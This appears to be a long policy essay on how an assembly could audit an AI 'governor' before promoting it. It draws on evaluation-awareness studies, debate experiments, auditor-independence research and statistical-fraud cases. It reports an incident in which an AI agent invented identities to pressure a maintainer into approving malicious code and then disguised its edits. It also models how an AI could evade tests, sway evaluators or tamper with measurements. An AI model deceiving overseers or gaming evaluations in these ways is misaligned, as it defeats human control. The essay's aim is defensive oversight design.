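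The assembly could hide tests among the governor's ordinary work. Suppose the assembly mixes ten invented cases with 990 real ones, and the governor misbehaves whenever it believes a case is real. If the governor recognises 80% of the tests and mistakes 20% of the real cases for tests, which is close to the accuracy of the best model in Li's study, it has an 89% chance of misbehaving in at least one test. But a cautious governor would misbehave only when it was nearly certain that a case was real. If its levels of suspicion follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real cases, it could misbehave in about 180 real cases with only a 5% chance of misbehaving in at least one test.

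More realistic tests would make that harder. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed much less evaluation awareness in simulated deployments than in traditional tests, with rates close to those in real use. Simulated deployment should work best for routine cases, such as a disputed benefit claim. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that some awareness may be unavoidable in high-stakes tasks, because models are probably not yet doing such work and could reasonably suspect a test. An offer of permanent authority over two million people would be especially likely to raise that suspicion.

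### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent put pressure on a real reviewer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on hacking challenges. In one of 122 runs, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where a human maintainer had to approve the change. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used these fake identities to press one maintainer for approval. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

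AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, but no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the incident is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed. AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

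Even so, the agent in this incident tried to deceive a person whose approval it needed, without being told to. At least one agent in that month's OpenAI incident had objected to social engineering, so agents differ in this kind of restraint.

The maintainer could also read the code, and a suspicious member of the public could open it safely on an isolated machine. The invented supporters did not change what the code did. A promotion panel member who received 40 letters from grateful residents would have nothing comparable to inspect and would have to find out whether the residents existed.

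### Reviewers under pressure

The maintainer owed the agent nothing, but analysts at the World Bank were in a weaker position when they compiled *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked countries by how easy it was to run a business there. In 2021 the bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The firm reported to the bank's board that September in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

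China had lobbied for a better ranking. It was the World Bank's third-largest shareholder, and the bank expected it to play a key role in a coming campaign to raise capital, according to the Press Herald. In the days before publication, staff tried adding Hong Kong's data to China's scores. When that failed, they changed China's indicators for starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. China stayed in 78th place instead of falling to 85th.

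According to Clinical Trials Arena, managers told the team to raise Saudi Arabia's score for the 2020 edition after Jordan came out ahead. Several employees attributed the changes for Azerbaijan to a senior figure's "personal animus" toward it. With correct data, Azerbaijan would have been among the ten most improved economies and Saudi Arabia would not have been first on that list, while the United Arab Emirates would have stayed 16th in the main ranking.

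The main dispute is over who was responsible. The investigators alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, became directly involved in efforts to raise China's ranking. She was head of the IMF by the time the findings came out, and said she fundamentally disagreed with those about her. The IMF's board kept her in her post after its own review. The changes to the data are better established. According to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*, the bank had already corrected all four countries' data after an internal audit, which followed staff complaints of "undue pressure". The bank ended the series in 2021.

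China could influence the bank without access to its spreadsheets because the bank's leaders had their own reasons to want China's goodwill. An AI governor could gain the same kind of influence by being useful. If it answers panel members' questions in seconds while the statistical office takes three weeks, the members will mostly ask the governor. Like the understaffed statistical office, they could come to depend on it, and they may hesitate to accuse a system they use every day.

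### AI models as judges

An AI evaluator could read every entry in the register and would not be flattered by grateful letters in quite the way a person might, but it has biases of its own. A 2023 study of language models as judges found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. They also tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

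Style can also influence an AI judge. When Li and colleagues had six models judge whether records came from real use, which model had written a record accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's records the most realistic, and the effect came mainly from how the models wrote rather than what users had asked them to do. The judges showed little sign of treating records from their own model family differently. They were rating realism rather than quality, but the result suggests that an AI evaluator could react to how the governor writes as well as to what it has done. The assembly could test for this by having another program rewrite the governor's report in a plain style and checking whether the evaluator's verdict changes.

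### Does debate help the judge?

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so that the judge only has to follow the argument. Experiments have given mixed results.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little better than a coin toss. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could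 easily be due to chance.

Debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. With debate, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance) and from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. The larger models could already answer many of the questions, so debate had less room to help them.

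Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, which may explain some of the disagreement. In their experiment, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge stopped approving wrong solutions. In those three, the judge also checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to treat the objections as one more opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the problems all had answers that a program could verify, unlike the question of whether an employment policy was good.

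In earlier experiments, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but it did not consistently help judges who already had all the information. The panel is like the judges who could not read the text, because the governor can read the whole register and the panel's members can't. A critic could help them a good deal if it had the same access as the governor.

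Training may strengthen debate, or it may teach the debaters to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training through debate led to less exploitation of the judge than a standard method did. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge even as accuracy on mathematical problems rose.

### What the panel would have to see for itself

The panel could start by drawing its own twelve names at random from the 12,000 people who left the register and sending someone to ask what they are doing now. A quarter of the 12,000 are sweeping parks, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of the twelve will be doing that. On average, three would be, enough to make the members ask why the governor's report mentioned none.

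The members would also need a critic with full access to the register and the governor's orders. The critic may not need to argue with the governor at length, because in Elasky's experiments a single critique gave the judge most of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The members should check a few of the critic's claims against the files, since they could otherwise end up trusting the critic in place of the governor.

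Evaluators should vote separately, in writing, before they discuss the case. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers by majority vote, groups of people went from 43% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the case after a debate did not improve accuracy further. Instructing panels of identical AI judges to reach consensus made their verdicts worse.

The panel's most useful document might be a list of the orders that officials vetoed. If officials stopped 40 of the governor's 1,000 orders, those 40 are the panel's best evidence of what the governor would have done without their veto. The panel should read the earliest ones most carefully, because a governor that learns which orders officials reject can stop proposing them until nobody can reject them.

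## Separating those who measure from the AI that is measured

The panel in the invented region can send an interviewer to ask twelve former jobseekers what they are doing now. But their answers are weak evidence if the AI governor hired the interviewer, pays the interviewer's wages or chose the twelve people. A governor can influence the people who measure it by appointing them, paying them, assigning them to cases, setting the definitions they use, seeing their results first or running their computers. Taking away each of these powers blocks a different kind of manipulation.

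### Six powers to take away

If the governor appoints the head of the statistical office, it can pick somebody compliant. If it can also dismiss the head, it can remove anyone who resists, as Argentina's government did at INDEC. The assembly can prevent both by appointing the head itself, for a fixed term that outlasts the trial, and allowing dismissal only on a few specified grounds. Somebody other than the governor should also draw up the shortlist of candidates.

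A governor that controls inspectors' pay can reward lenient inspectors and leave a strict office short of staff. Paying inspectors from a separate fund prevents this. But even inspectors with secure jobs and fixed wages vary in how careful they are, so a governor that chooses who inspects what could send the least careful to the dirtiest streets. Assigning inspectors to streets by lot would prevent that.

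Fixing the definitions before the trial stops the governor from passing by counting trainees as students. Publishing each figure to everyone at the same time also keeps the governor from seeing drafts early and asking for a recheck only when the result is unfavorable, such as a rate of 5.1%.

The power to run the office's computers is probably the most dangerous, because a governor that has it can regain several of the others. Even with no formal authority over the office, a governor that administers the network can read the draft rate, find out which entries the clerks will recheck, and change a definition in the program without changing the published wording.

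### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such separations work comes from a two-year field experiment on human auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had to send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

As safeguards, the system barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But some auditors were evidently still making up readings. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the readings at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

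Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, paid from a central fund at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these "back-checks" earned more.

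Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old rules. Auditors working under those rules had reported only 7% of factories over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

| Share of soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
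|---|---|---|
| Factories under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not simply attract more honest ones.

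Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest factories seem to have cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, so honest readings would have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

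The experiment tested the new rules as one package, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, a factory could bribe an auditor who was paid a fixed fee. The auditors' readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised.

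The auditors still told factories in advance when they would visit, so a factory could run its filters just for the visit. Separating the auditor from the factory did nothing to prevent this kind of gaming. An AI governor might also be able to influence auditors in ways a textile factory could not.

### Laws written for ministers

Several legal systems already protect statisticians from governments. Under the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), statistical agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, may comment on the misuse of statistics, and should use data about individuals only for statistical purposes. The principles are a General Assembly resolution, so they become law only where a country enacts them.

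European law goes further. *Ensuring the Professional Independence of European Statistics* (O'Hanlon, 2026), by a former head of Ireland's statistics office, traces how it developed. A code of practice made professional independence its first principle in 2005, and a 2015 regulation gave the main protections legal force. The head of a national statistics office alone decides its methods and the content and timing of its releases, and may not take instructions from any government or "other institution, body, office or entity". National law must list the grounds for dismissing the head, which cannot include reasons that compromise professional independence.

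The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024), a further amendment, is in force. Its preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)402*, calls for governments to choose and dismiss the heads of statistical offices on clear professional criteria. The code will soon change again, according to Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025).

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 made the UK Statistics Authority answerable to Parliament rather than to a minister. But the Act still let ministers set the rules on who may see figures before their release.

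In October 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a rule titled *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*. It requires statistical agencies to be accurate and objective and to keep people's answers confidential, and it requires all other federal agencies to enable and support their work (OMB, 2024). The chief statistician, who works inside OMB, coordinates the 16 recognised statistical agencies and units, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025).

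Of these rules, the European ban on instructions fits an AI governor best, because the governor is plausibly an "entity" and a head of the statistical office who obeyed it would break the law. But the ban covers only instructions, and an AI governor that codes the office's notes could influence a statistic without giving any. Both the European rule and the UN principles would seem to allow the office to buy the governor's program on purely professional grounds.

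The American duty to support statistical agencies falls on other agencies, so it would bind an AI governor only through the agency whose powers the governor exercised. If a promotion put the governor in charge of OMB, the official who coordinates the statistical agencies would work for the AI those agencies were measuring. The British arrangement would carry over more easily because the region's statistical office could answer to the assembly, but the assembly would have to set the rules on early access itself.

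Confidentiality rules would forbid the governor from using a woman's survey answers when it decides on her housing benefit. But these rules depend on the survey office being able to keep its data from the rest of government, and if the governor's program processes the survey, the governor already has her answers.

These laws also rely on penalties that matter to people. A minister who pressures a statistician risks a scandal and perhaps losing the next election. An AI governor might care about neither, so the assembly would need a penalty that affects promotion directly. For example, any proven interference could restart the four quarters.

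Legal protection can fail even against human opponents, as it did in Greece. The European code gave the head of a statistics office sole responsibility for methods and releases, yet a Greek court convicted Andreas Georgiou, who headed Greece's office, for publishing without a board vote. O'Hanlon says the Greek courts misread the code and that nobody challenged their reading on behalf of the European statistical system. Georgiou had to rely on donations and free legal help. O'Hanlon wants governments to cover senior statisticians' legal costs in such cases, and wants independent bodies with the staff and authority to investigate interference and speak publicly about it. An AI governor could draft hundreds of legal complaints in an afternoon, so the region's statisticians would need that protection even more.

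### Software independence

Voting security researchers have a test for whether a result depends on trusting a machine. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome.

A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test. If its program moves one vote in 20 to another candidate, there is no other record that would show the change. A machine that scans paper ballots passes, even if its software is just as faulty, because officials can find the errors by counting the paper by hand.

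In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of a voting system's software. If the adversary could then rig the election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. He recommends checking the election's results rather than the voting system, because proving that a large program has no errors is practically impossible.

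Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, put the idea into mathematics. Let R(v) be the set of results that correct software could produce from the votes v, and let a be an audit that returns F when it finds the outcome wrong. In a strong version of the definition, every possible run E′ of every altered program must satisfy

result(E′) ∈ R(v) or a(E′) = F.

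Each run therefore either gives a legitimate result or fails the audit. A weaker version of this requirement is that a program capable of false results must fail the audit on at least one run. A program that the audit catches once in a million runs could satisfy the weaker version, so the assembly should want the stronger one.

Jamroga and colleagues note that the definition extends easily from software to hardware, people and procedures. For an AI governor, it should cover everything in the measurement chain that the governor can alter. The definition then requires that no undetected change the governor makes to the measurement can undetectably change the result of the promotion test. R(v) becomes the set of results that honest measurement could produce from the region's actual state.

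The requirement covers tampering but not gaming or persuasion. If 3,000 people sweep parks during the week of the count, an honest count would also record them as employed. Rivest gives the example of a voting screen that shows one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. Software independence does not address this because there is no correct outcome until the voter has chosen. Similarly, an audit of the region's poll could confirm that 55% of people approve of the governor without revealing that the governor talked them into approving.

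### Putting the region to the test

Suppose the governor can secretly change any entry in the jobseekers' register. The unemployment rate still meets the test if clerks outside the governor's control ask a random sample of people whether they have work. The sample size needed depends on how narrowly the governor passed.

If the office reports 4.9%, or 49,000 people, the governor needs more than 1,000 false closures to hide a failure. If all of these are among the 12,000 people who left the register that quarter, the clerks have a 95% chance of finding at least one by questioning 35 of those people. If the office reports 4.99%, just over 100 false closures could hide a failure, and the clerks would have to question about 360 people for the same chance. In practice they would have to question more, because some closures are honest mistakes and the clerks must estimate how many.

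Rivest also distinguishes systems in which officials can correct a detected error without rerunning the election. The unemployment rate could come close to this, because clerks can interview more people and revise the figure. Air readings are harder to correct because nobody can sample last month's air. The assembly could have a second sampler at each station collect dust on filters for a laboratory to weigh later. Without the filters, it would have to discard the quarter's readings if it found an error.

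An audit offers no protection if nobody carries it out. Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check the paper record a machine prints for them. They also stress that a system is independent only relative to audits that are legal and affordable. The promotion rule should therefore require that the recheck be funded in advance and done before every vote, and the panel should have no power to waive it.

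Rivest considers three substitutes and finds them all inadequate. Officials could test voting machines during an election, but malicious code might receive a signal that it was being tested. They could confirm that each machine runs the certified program, but that program may itself contain errors. They could also run machines from different suppliers side by side, but this would be difficult and the result would still depend on software. Similarly, a second AI model from another company might catch some of the governor's errors, but clerks would still have to question real people.

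### Requirements for the measuring office

Under this test, the clerks who do the recheck should work for the statistical office and have no job, contract or promised post with the governor's department. A public lottery held after the quarter ends should decide which clerk checks which cases, so that the governor can't prepare those cases. The clerks should record the answers on paper or on computers with no connection to the governor's network.

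The company that built the governor probably gains from its promotion, so it should not supply the office's software or maintain its servers. The office should not use a copy of the governor's model for its checks, because copies may cooperate with each other. The program that calculates the final rate should be simple enough that outsiders can write their own version and compare the results. Jamroga and colleagues use a similar argument to justify trusting the software in an audit.

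Before the trial starts, the office should publish its definitions, the program that applies them and some worked cases, such as a trainee nurse who works two evenings a week. Any later improvement should go into a separate series until the trial ends.

The assembly should put the whole measuring budget for the trial into an account where the governor cannot reduce or delay it, and the budget must be large enough to pay for honest measurement. In Gujarat, any auditor who took honest readings for the old fee would have lost money. The European rules are weak here because they let the head of a statistics office comment on the budget but do not guarantee one.

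### The cost of shutting AI out

One objection to these rules is that they would make statistics slower and perhaps worse. The neural network at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics seems to make fewer coding errors than people, so banning AI to avoid a possible bias could introduce more errors. If the rate arrives two months late, the assembly may miss the start of a recession.

The region can avoid much of this cost by letting AI do the work without relying on its answers. As before, the office has 40,000 notes to code, about half of which describe unemployed people. Nine clerks need a month to code them all by hand. One clerk could code a random sample of 4,000 in that time, but the resulting estimate of the number of unemployed people would have a margin of error of about 590, or 0.06 percentage points of the labour force.

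The office could instead have an AI program code all 40,000 notes and then use the clerk's 4,000 to correct the program's total. If the program counts too few people as unemployed in the sample, the office adds the same proportion back to the total. With a program that is 92% accurate, the margin of error falls to about 330 people, which is smaller than the clerk could achieve alone. The correction also keeps a bias in the program from biasing the final total.

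This would work even with the governor's own program, if the program finished coding before the office drew the sample and could not alter the clerk's answers. A dishonest program could make the estimate less precise but could not reliably push it in one direction. The notes would still have to be true, and the governor would see confidential data, so using another supplier is better. For estimating the rate, though, the random sample matters more than the choice of program.

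Excluding AI does more harm where people can't do the work well. Nobody can read every page of a million-page record of the governor's orders, and a random sample of pages could miss a pattern spread across all of them. The office would probably need AI to search the record and people to confirm what it found. Those people would have no similar way to check what the AI had overlooked.

### Measurers who would lose from promotion

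Measurers who are kept separate from the governor can still be biased against it. Officials who approve the governor's orders would lose that power if the governor were promoted, and statisticians might expect to lose their jobs later. Both groups would have a reason to make a good record look bad. If clerks changed one doubtful note in 40 from "employed" to "unemployed", the reported rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, enough to turn a passing rate of 4.95% into a failing one.

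Jamroga and colleagues point out that the original definition of software independence, taken literally, allows a system that rejects every declared outcome, because it does not penalize false alarms. Even rare false alarms add up over a trial. If each quarterly audit wrongly fails an honest governor 5% of the time, independently of the others, the governor has an 81% chance of passing four in a row. With a false alarm rate of 20%, the chance is only 41%.

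The assembly may prefer wrongly failing a governor to wrongly promoting one, since a governor that fails can try again, while a promotion may be permanent. But this bias would delay good policies and could encourage tampering. A governor that could never pass honestly would be in the same position as the agents given impossible tasks in OpenAI's hacking test.

One remedy is to keep the measuring office outside the governor's authority at every stage, so that its staff have less to fear if the governor is promoted. Another is to hide from the clerks which notes affect the vote. The office could remove names and dates from all the notes, then mix the region's notes with those from neighbouring regions and earlier years. A clerk who wanted the governor to fail would then have to make unemployment look worse across the whole mix, and the office could detect the change from the old notes.

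As a third remedy, based on Gujarat's accuracy bonus, the assembly could dock a clerk's pay for errors in either direction. Gujarat's formula averaged the differences between audits and back-checks, so a reading that was too high could cancel one that was too low. The region should count each error separately. The recheckers should also come from somewhere with no stake in the promotion.

The governor should be able to dispute a figure in public, with evidence. But if it disputed only the mistakes that made it look bad, correcting them would bias the rate. For every 100 entries the governor challenges, the office could recheck another 100 chosen at random and use only those to correct the rate.

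### People whom no rule separates from the governor

The clerks, panel members and back-checkers live in the region the AI governor runs. Their children attend its schools, and their parents may be waiting for its housing decisions. The governor can therefore pressure them without sending an instruction or touching the office's computers. It can also talk to them, and the experiments with debating champions suggest it might be very persuasive.

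Choosing panel members by lot at the last moment makes them harder to win over. If the governor knows the seven members a year ahead, it needs to win over only four to have a majority. If the assembly instead draws the seven from a pool of 200 on the morning of the vote, a governor that has won over 40 of the 200 has only about a 3% chance of getting a majority. The assembly could also recruit back-checkers from other regions, who don't depend on the governor for services, and keep their names secret until they arrive.

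These measures work against a governor that has to influence people one at a time, but much less well against one that can persuade most of the pool through the news, schools and public services it runs. A lottery would then mostly pick people the governor had already persuaded. A much more capable system might also exploit a weakness in the office's computers that no auditor has thought of, even if the office strictly bans connecting them to the governor's network.

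Separation is most useful while the governor is still too weak to get around it. Before each promotion, the assembly could hire people and AI systems to attack the measuring office using the abilities the governor is known to have. If they changed the reported unemployment rate without anyone noticing, the governor's record would be too unreliable to justify promotion, even if the governor had done nothing wrong. If they failed, the assembly would learn less, because the governor might be more capable than the attackers.

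### Detecting when a measure stops working

A measuring office that was independent when the trial began may not remain independent. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that overseers regularly examine their own instruments as well as the AI. Its central question is whether an evaluation still measures what people think it measures.

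The essay calls for a body whose main task is to evaluate the evaluations. It would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to top scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and scores that improve while real-world results do not. Using several evaluators with different incentives would make it harder for anyone to capture them all. Every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone confirmed that it still worked.

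In the region, such a body might notice that reported unemployment had stayed at 4.9% for three quarters while spending on benefits kept rising. The governor could have an honest explanation, but the body would have grounds to investigate before the fourth quarter. If the 5% rule had a sunset clause, the governor could not be promoted under it after it expired.

The essay argues that every metric decays under enough pressure and that better tests can't prevent this. That is probably too strong, since the Brazilian admission exam became more informative when the stakes rose. The essay also acknowledges that existing institutions can't yet work as it proposes. It gives examples of measures that failed, but no trial in which a body caught such a failure in time.

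Their proposal also conflicts with fixing definitions in advance. If an overseer can revise a failing measure during the trial, the governor can lobby for changes, any of which could decide whether it passes. One compromise is to let the overseer suspend the trial at any time but change the measures only between trials. The overseer would then have to discard some good quarters whenever a measure failed, and officials who opposed promotion might use suspension to delay it. A suspension should therefore require published evidence and end after a set period unless the overseer justifies it again.

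Separation alone would not prevent the kind of failure in the essay's example of the Hubble Space Telescope. Engineers tested the telescope's main mirror before its launch in 1990 and concluded that it had the right shape. The mirror was wrong by just over two microns, roughly a fiftieth of the width of a human hair, because the testing instruments were out of calibration and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check. The error required no deception, and the region's office could likewise have honest staff, its own computers and a protected budget but still report the wrong figure if all its checks relied on the same faulty instrument.

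## Independent data sources and how many are enough

Before launch, two simpler instruments showed signs of the error in Hubble's mirror. The engineers dismissed them because they were less precise than the main instrument, which was wrong. An assembly with several sources of data could make the same mistake. It needs an independent source, meaning data about the same outcome that the AI governor cannot alter by the means it uses to alter the others. It also needs a reason to believe that source when it contradicts the official figure.

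### Supermarket prices in Argentina

While Argentina's government controlled INDEC, an economist in Massachusetts measured the country's inflation without using INDEC's price data. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, used software to record the price of every product on a large supermarket's website each day from October 2007 to March 2011. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and combined the categories using the official index's weights. Online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the official index for the same categories rose by 8.38%.

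The gap alone could have meant that websites are a poor guide to prices. Cavallo therefore made a similar comparison in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where the online and official measures nearly agreed. Average inflation in Chile was 3.00% online and 3.19% officially. Even in Venezuela, where inflation was far higher, the figures were 27.43% and 29.38%.

He also tested explanations specific to Argentina. The supermarket did not seem unusual, since a small online shop for richer customers showed similarly high inflation. Price controls on the goods INDEC sampled did not seem to explain its lower figures either. Prices of the 597 products that the website marked as controlled rose about as fast as the rest, because shops raised them once each control ended. To check whether the method was at fault, he copied the official basket of basic foods. By March 2011, its price had risen by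 91% online and by 31% in INDEC's version.

The online goods made up just under half of Argentina's consumer price index, so the study provides little evidence about rents or bus fares. For food and household goods, it is hard to think of any remaining honest explanation.

Official inflation rose and fell at the same times as online inflation, and Cavallo could roughly reproduce the official index by taking a third of the online rate. He guesses that somebody altered the final totals, which only a handful of people saw, instead of thousands of individual prices. Whatever the method, an auditor who looked only at the shape of INDEC's series would have found little wrong with it. An AI governor that multiplied every air-quality reading by 0.9 would be equally hard to catch without an outside measure of the level.

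### Night lights and reported growth

Places usually get brighter at night as their economies grow, and satellites record the light. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, used this to look for governments that overstate growth. He compared the percentage growth in GDP that countries report for each 1% growth in their light, which is the elasticity of reported GDP with respect to light.

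In a simplified version, true growth is βl, where l is the growth in light. A government that exaggerates by a share m reports

(1 + m)βl.

If democracies report growth honestly, the elasticity of their reported GDP to night-time light is β. If autocracies have the same true elasticity but overstate growth by a proportion m, their reported elasticity is (1 + m)β, and dividing it by β gives 1 + m. Using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, Martinez found that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of true growth of 2% being reported as 2.7%.

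The method attributes any difference in β to lying, even if it has another cause. An autocracy might report more growth for the same light because its economy relies on different industries, or because its towns already had electricity. Martinez adjusted for many such differences and the gap remained. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (Martinez, 2017), also reports that the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid. This is a better argument that the gap reflects lying, because there is no obvious reason for the effects of electrification to vary with the timing of elections.

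The 35% is also relative to democracies, so if democracies exaggerate their growth too, autocracies exaggerate theirs by more than 35%. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used night lights to check democracies' growth figures and found that overstating growth by about 1% preceded a 0.5% increase in the share of voters who intended to support the incumbent.

Night-time light is an imprecise measure of a single region's economy. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, by Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, recommends giving light and official figures roughly equal weight in countries with poor national accounts, so even there light supplements the accounts without replacing them. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) found that the relationship between light and economic activity varies between places and scales, and that errors grow in dim areas. In the invented region, satellite data might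 reveal that a reported boom never happened, but would not detect a difference of 3,000 jobs in a labour force of a million.

One way to judge such a measure is to test it on known frauds. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025), which compares cities' reported GDP with their night lights, checks whether its measure behaves as expected in documented cases of falsification. The assembly could test its own sources the same way, using the team it hires to attack the measuring office.

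### Crimes that the police did not record

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime in the past year and whether the police found out. Statisticians scale up the answers to estimate how many crimes the police heard about, then divide the number the police recorded by this estimate, using only types of crime that both sources cover. The ratio would be 1 if the police recorded every crime they heard about and both sources covered the same people.

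According to the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018), a national recording standard raised the ratio of police-recorded crime to survey-estimated crime to about 0.9 by 2003/04, but it fell to about 0.7 by 2012/13. For domestic burglary, which the two sources ought to measure alike, the ratio fell from 0.88 to 0.60. Police forces were under pressure to show falling crime in those years, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) took the growing gap as a sign that they were gradually abandoning the counting rules. Crime did fall, as the survey also showed, but police records exaggerated the decline.

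In January 2014, police crime figures for England and Wales lost their official quality mark, and the regulator set 16 requirements for getting it back (Pullinger, *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, 2015). A parliamentary committee blamed numerical targets for giving officers a reason to misrecord crimes. Its inquiry began with a London constable, James Patrick, who said the force had pushed him out for speaking up (UK Parliament, *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics*, 2014).

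The police inspectorate then followed individual reports through the system. HMIC's *Crime Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014) examined 6,880 reported crimes and found that officers had failed to record 19% of them, including 33% of the violent crimes. Officers had also wrongly cancelled 664 of the 3,246 cancelled records that inspectors reviewed, including more than 200 records of rape.

Inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation and found little hard evidence of it. They mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules, although several forces accepted that targets had distorted their recording in the past. In the inspectorate's staff survey, 39% of those who made recording decisions reported performance and other pressures, according to Public Sector Executive. The survey of victims had revealed missing crimes, but neither it nor the audit could establish how many officers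 left them out on purpose. An assembly that found 3,000 false closures would have the same difficulty establishing intent, which is another reason for a rule that applies regardless of intent, like China's rule on spraying monitors.

Once inspectors began visiting regularly, the ratio rose, and it kept rising past 1. In the year to March 2024 it was 1.63, so the police recorded 63% more crime than the survey's estimate of what they had heard about. The ONS attributes most of this gap to what the survey leaves out. The survey's main figures exclude businesses and victims under 16, and they cap the number of times one person can report the same kind of crime. People also conceal domestic violence from interviewers. When respondents answered in private on a computer, the survey implied 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force, compared with 72,000 when they were asked face to face.

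Francis and Walby (2025), in *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime*, go further and argue that the survey has always underestimated violence, and that this became visible only once police records improved. They estimate about 5.2 million violent offences in 2022/23, more than five times the survey's figure. The survey's response rate had dropped to 42%, and in 2022 the survey temporarily lost its own quality mark.

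So the source that exposed the police was badly wrong about the level of violence. It could still show that recording had deteriorated, because most of its omissions were the same in 2012 as in 2004 and largely cancelled out in the comparison. For the same reason, the assembly should start its second source some years before the trial, so that it knows the usual gap between the sources and can look for changes in it.

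### Inspecting a party that may cheat

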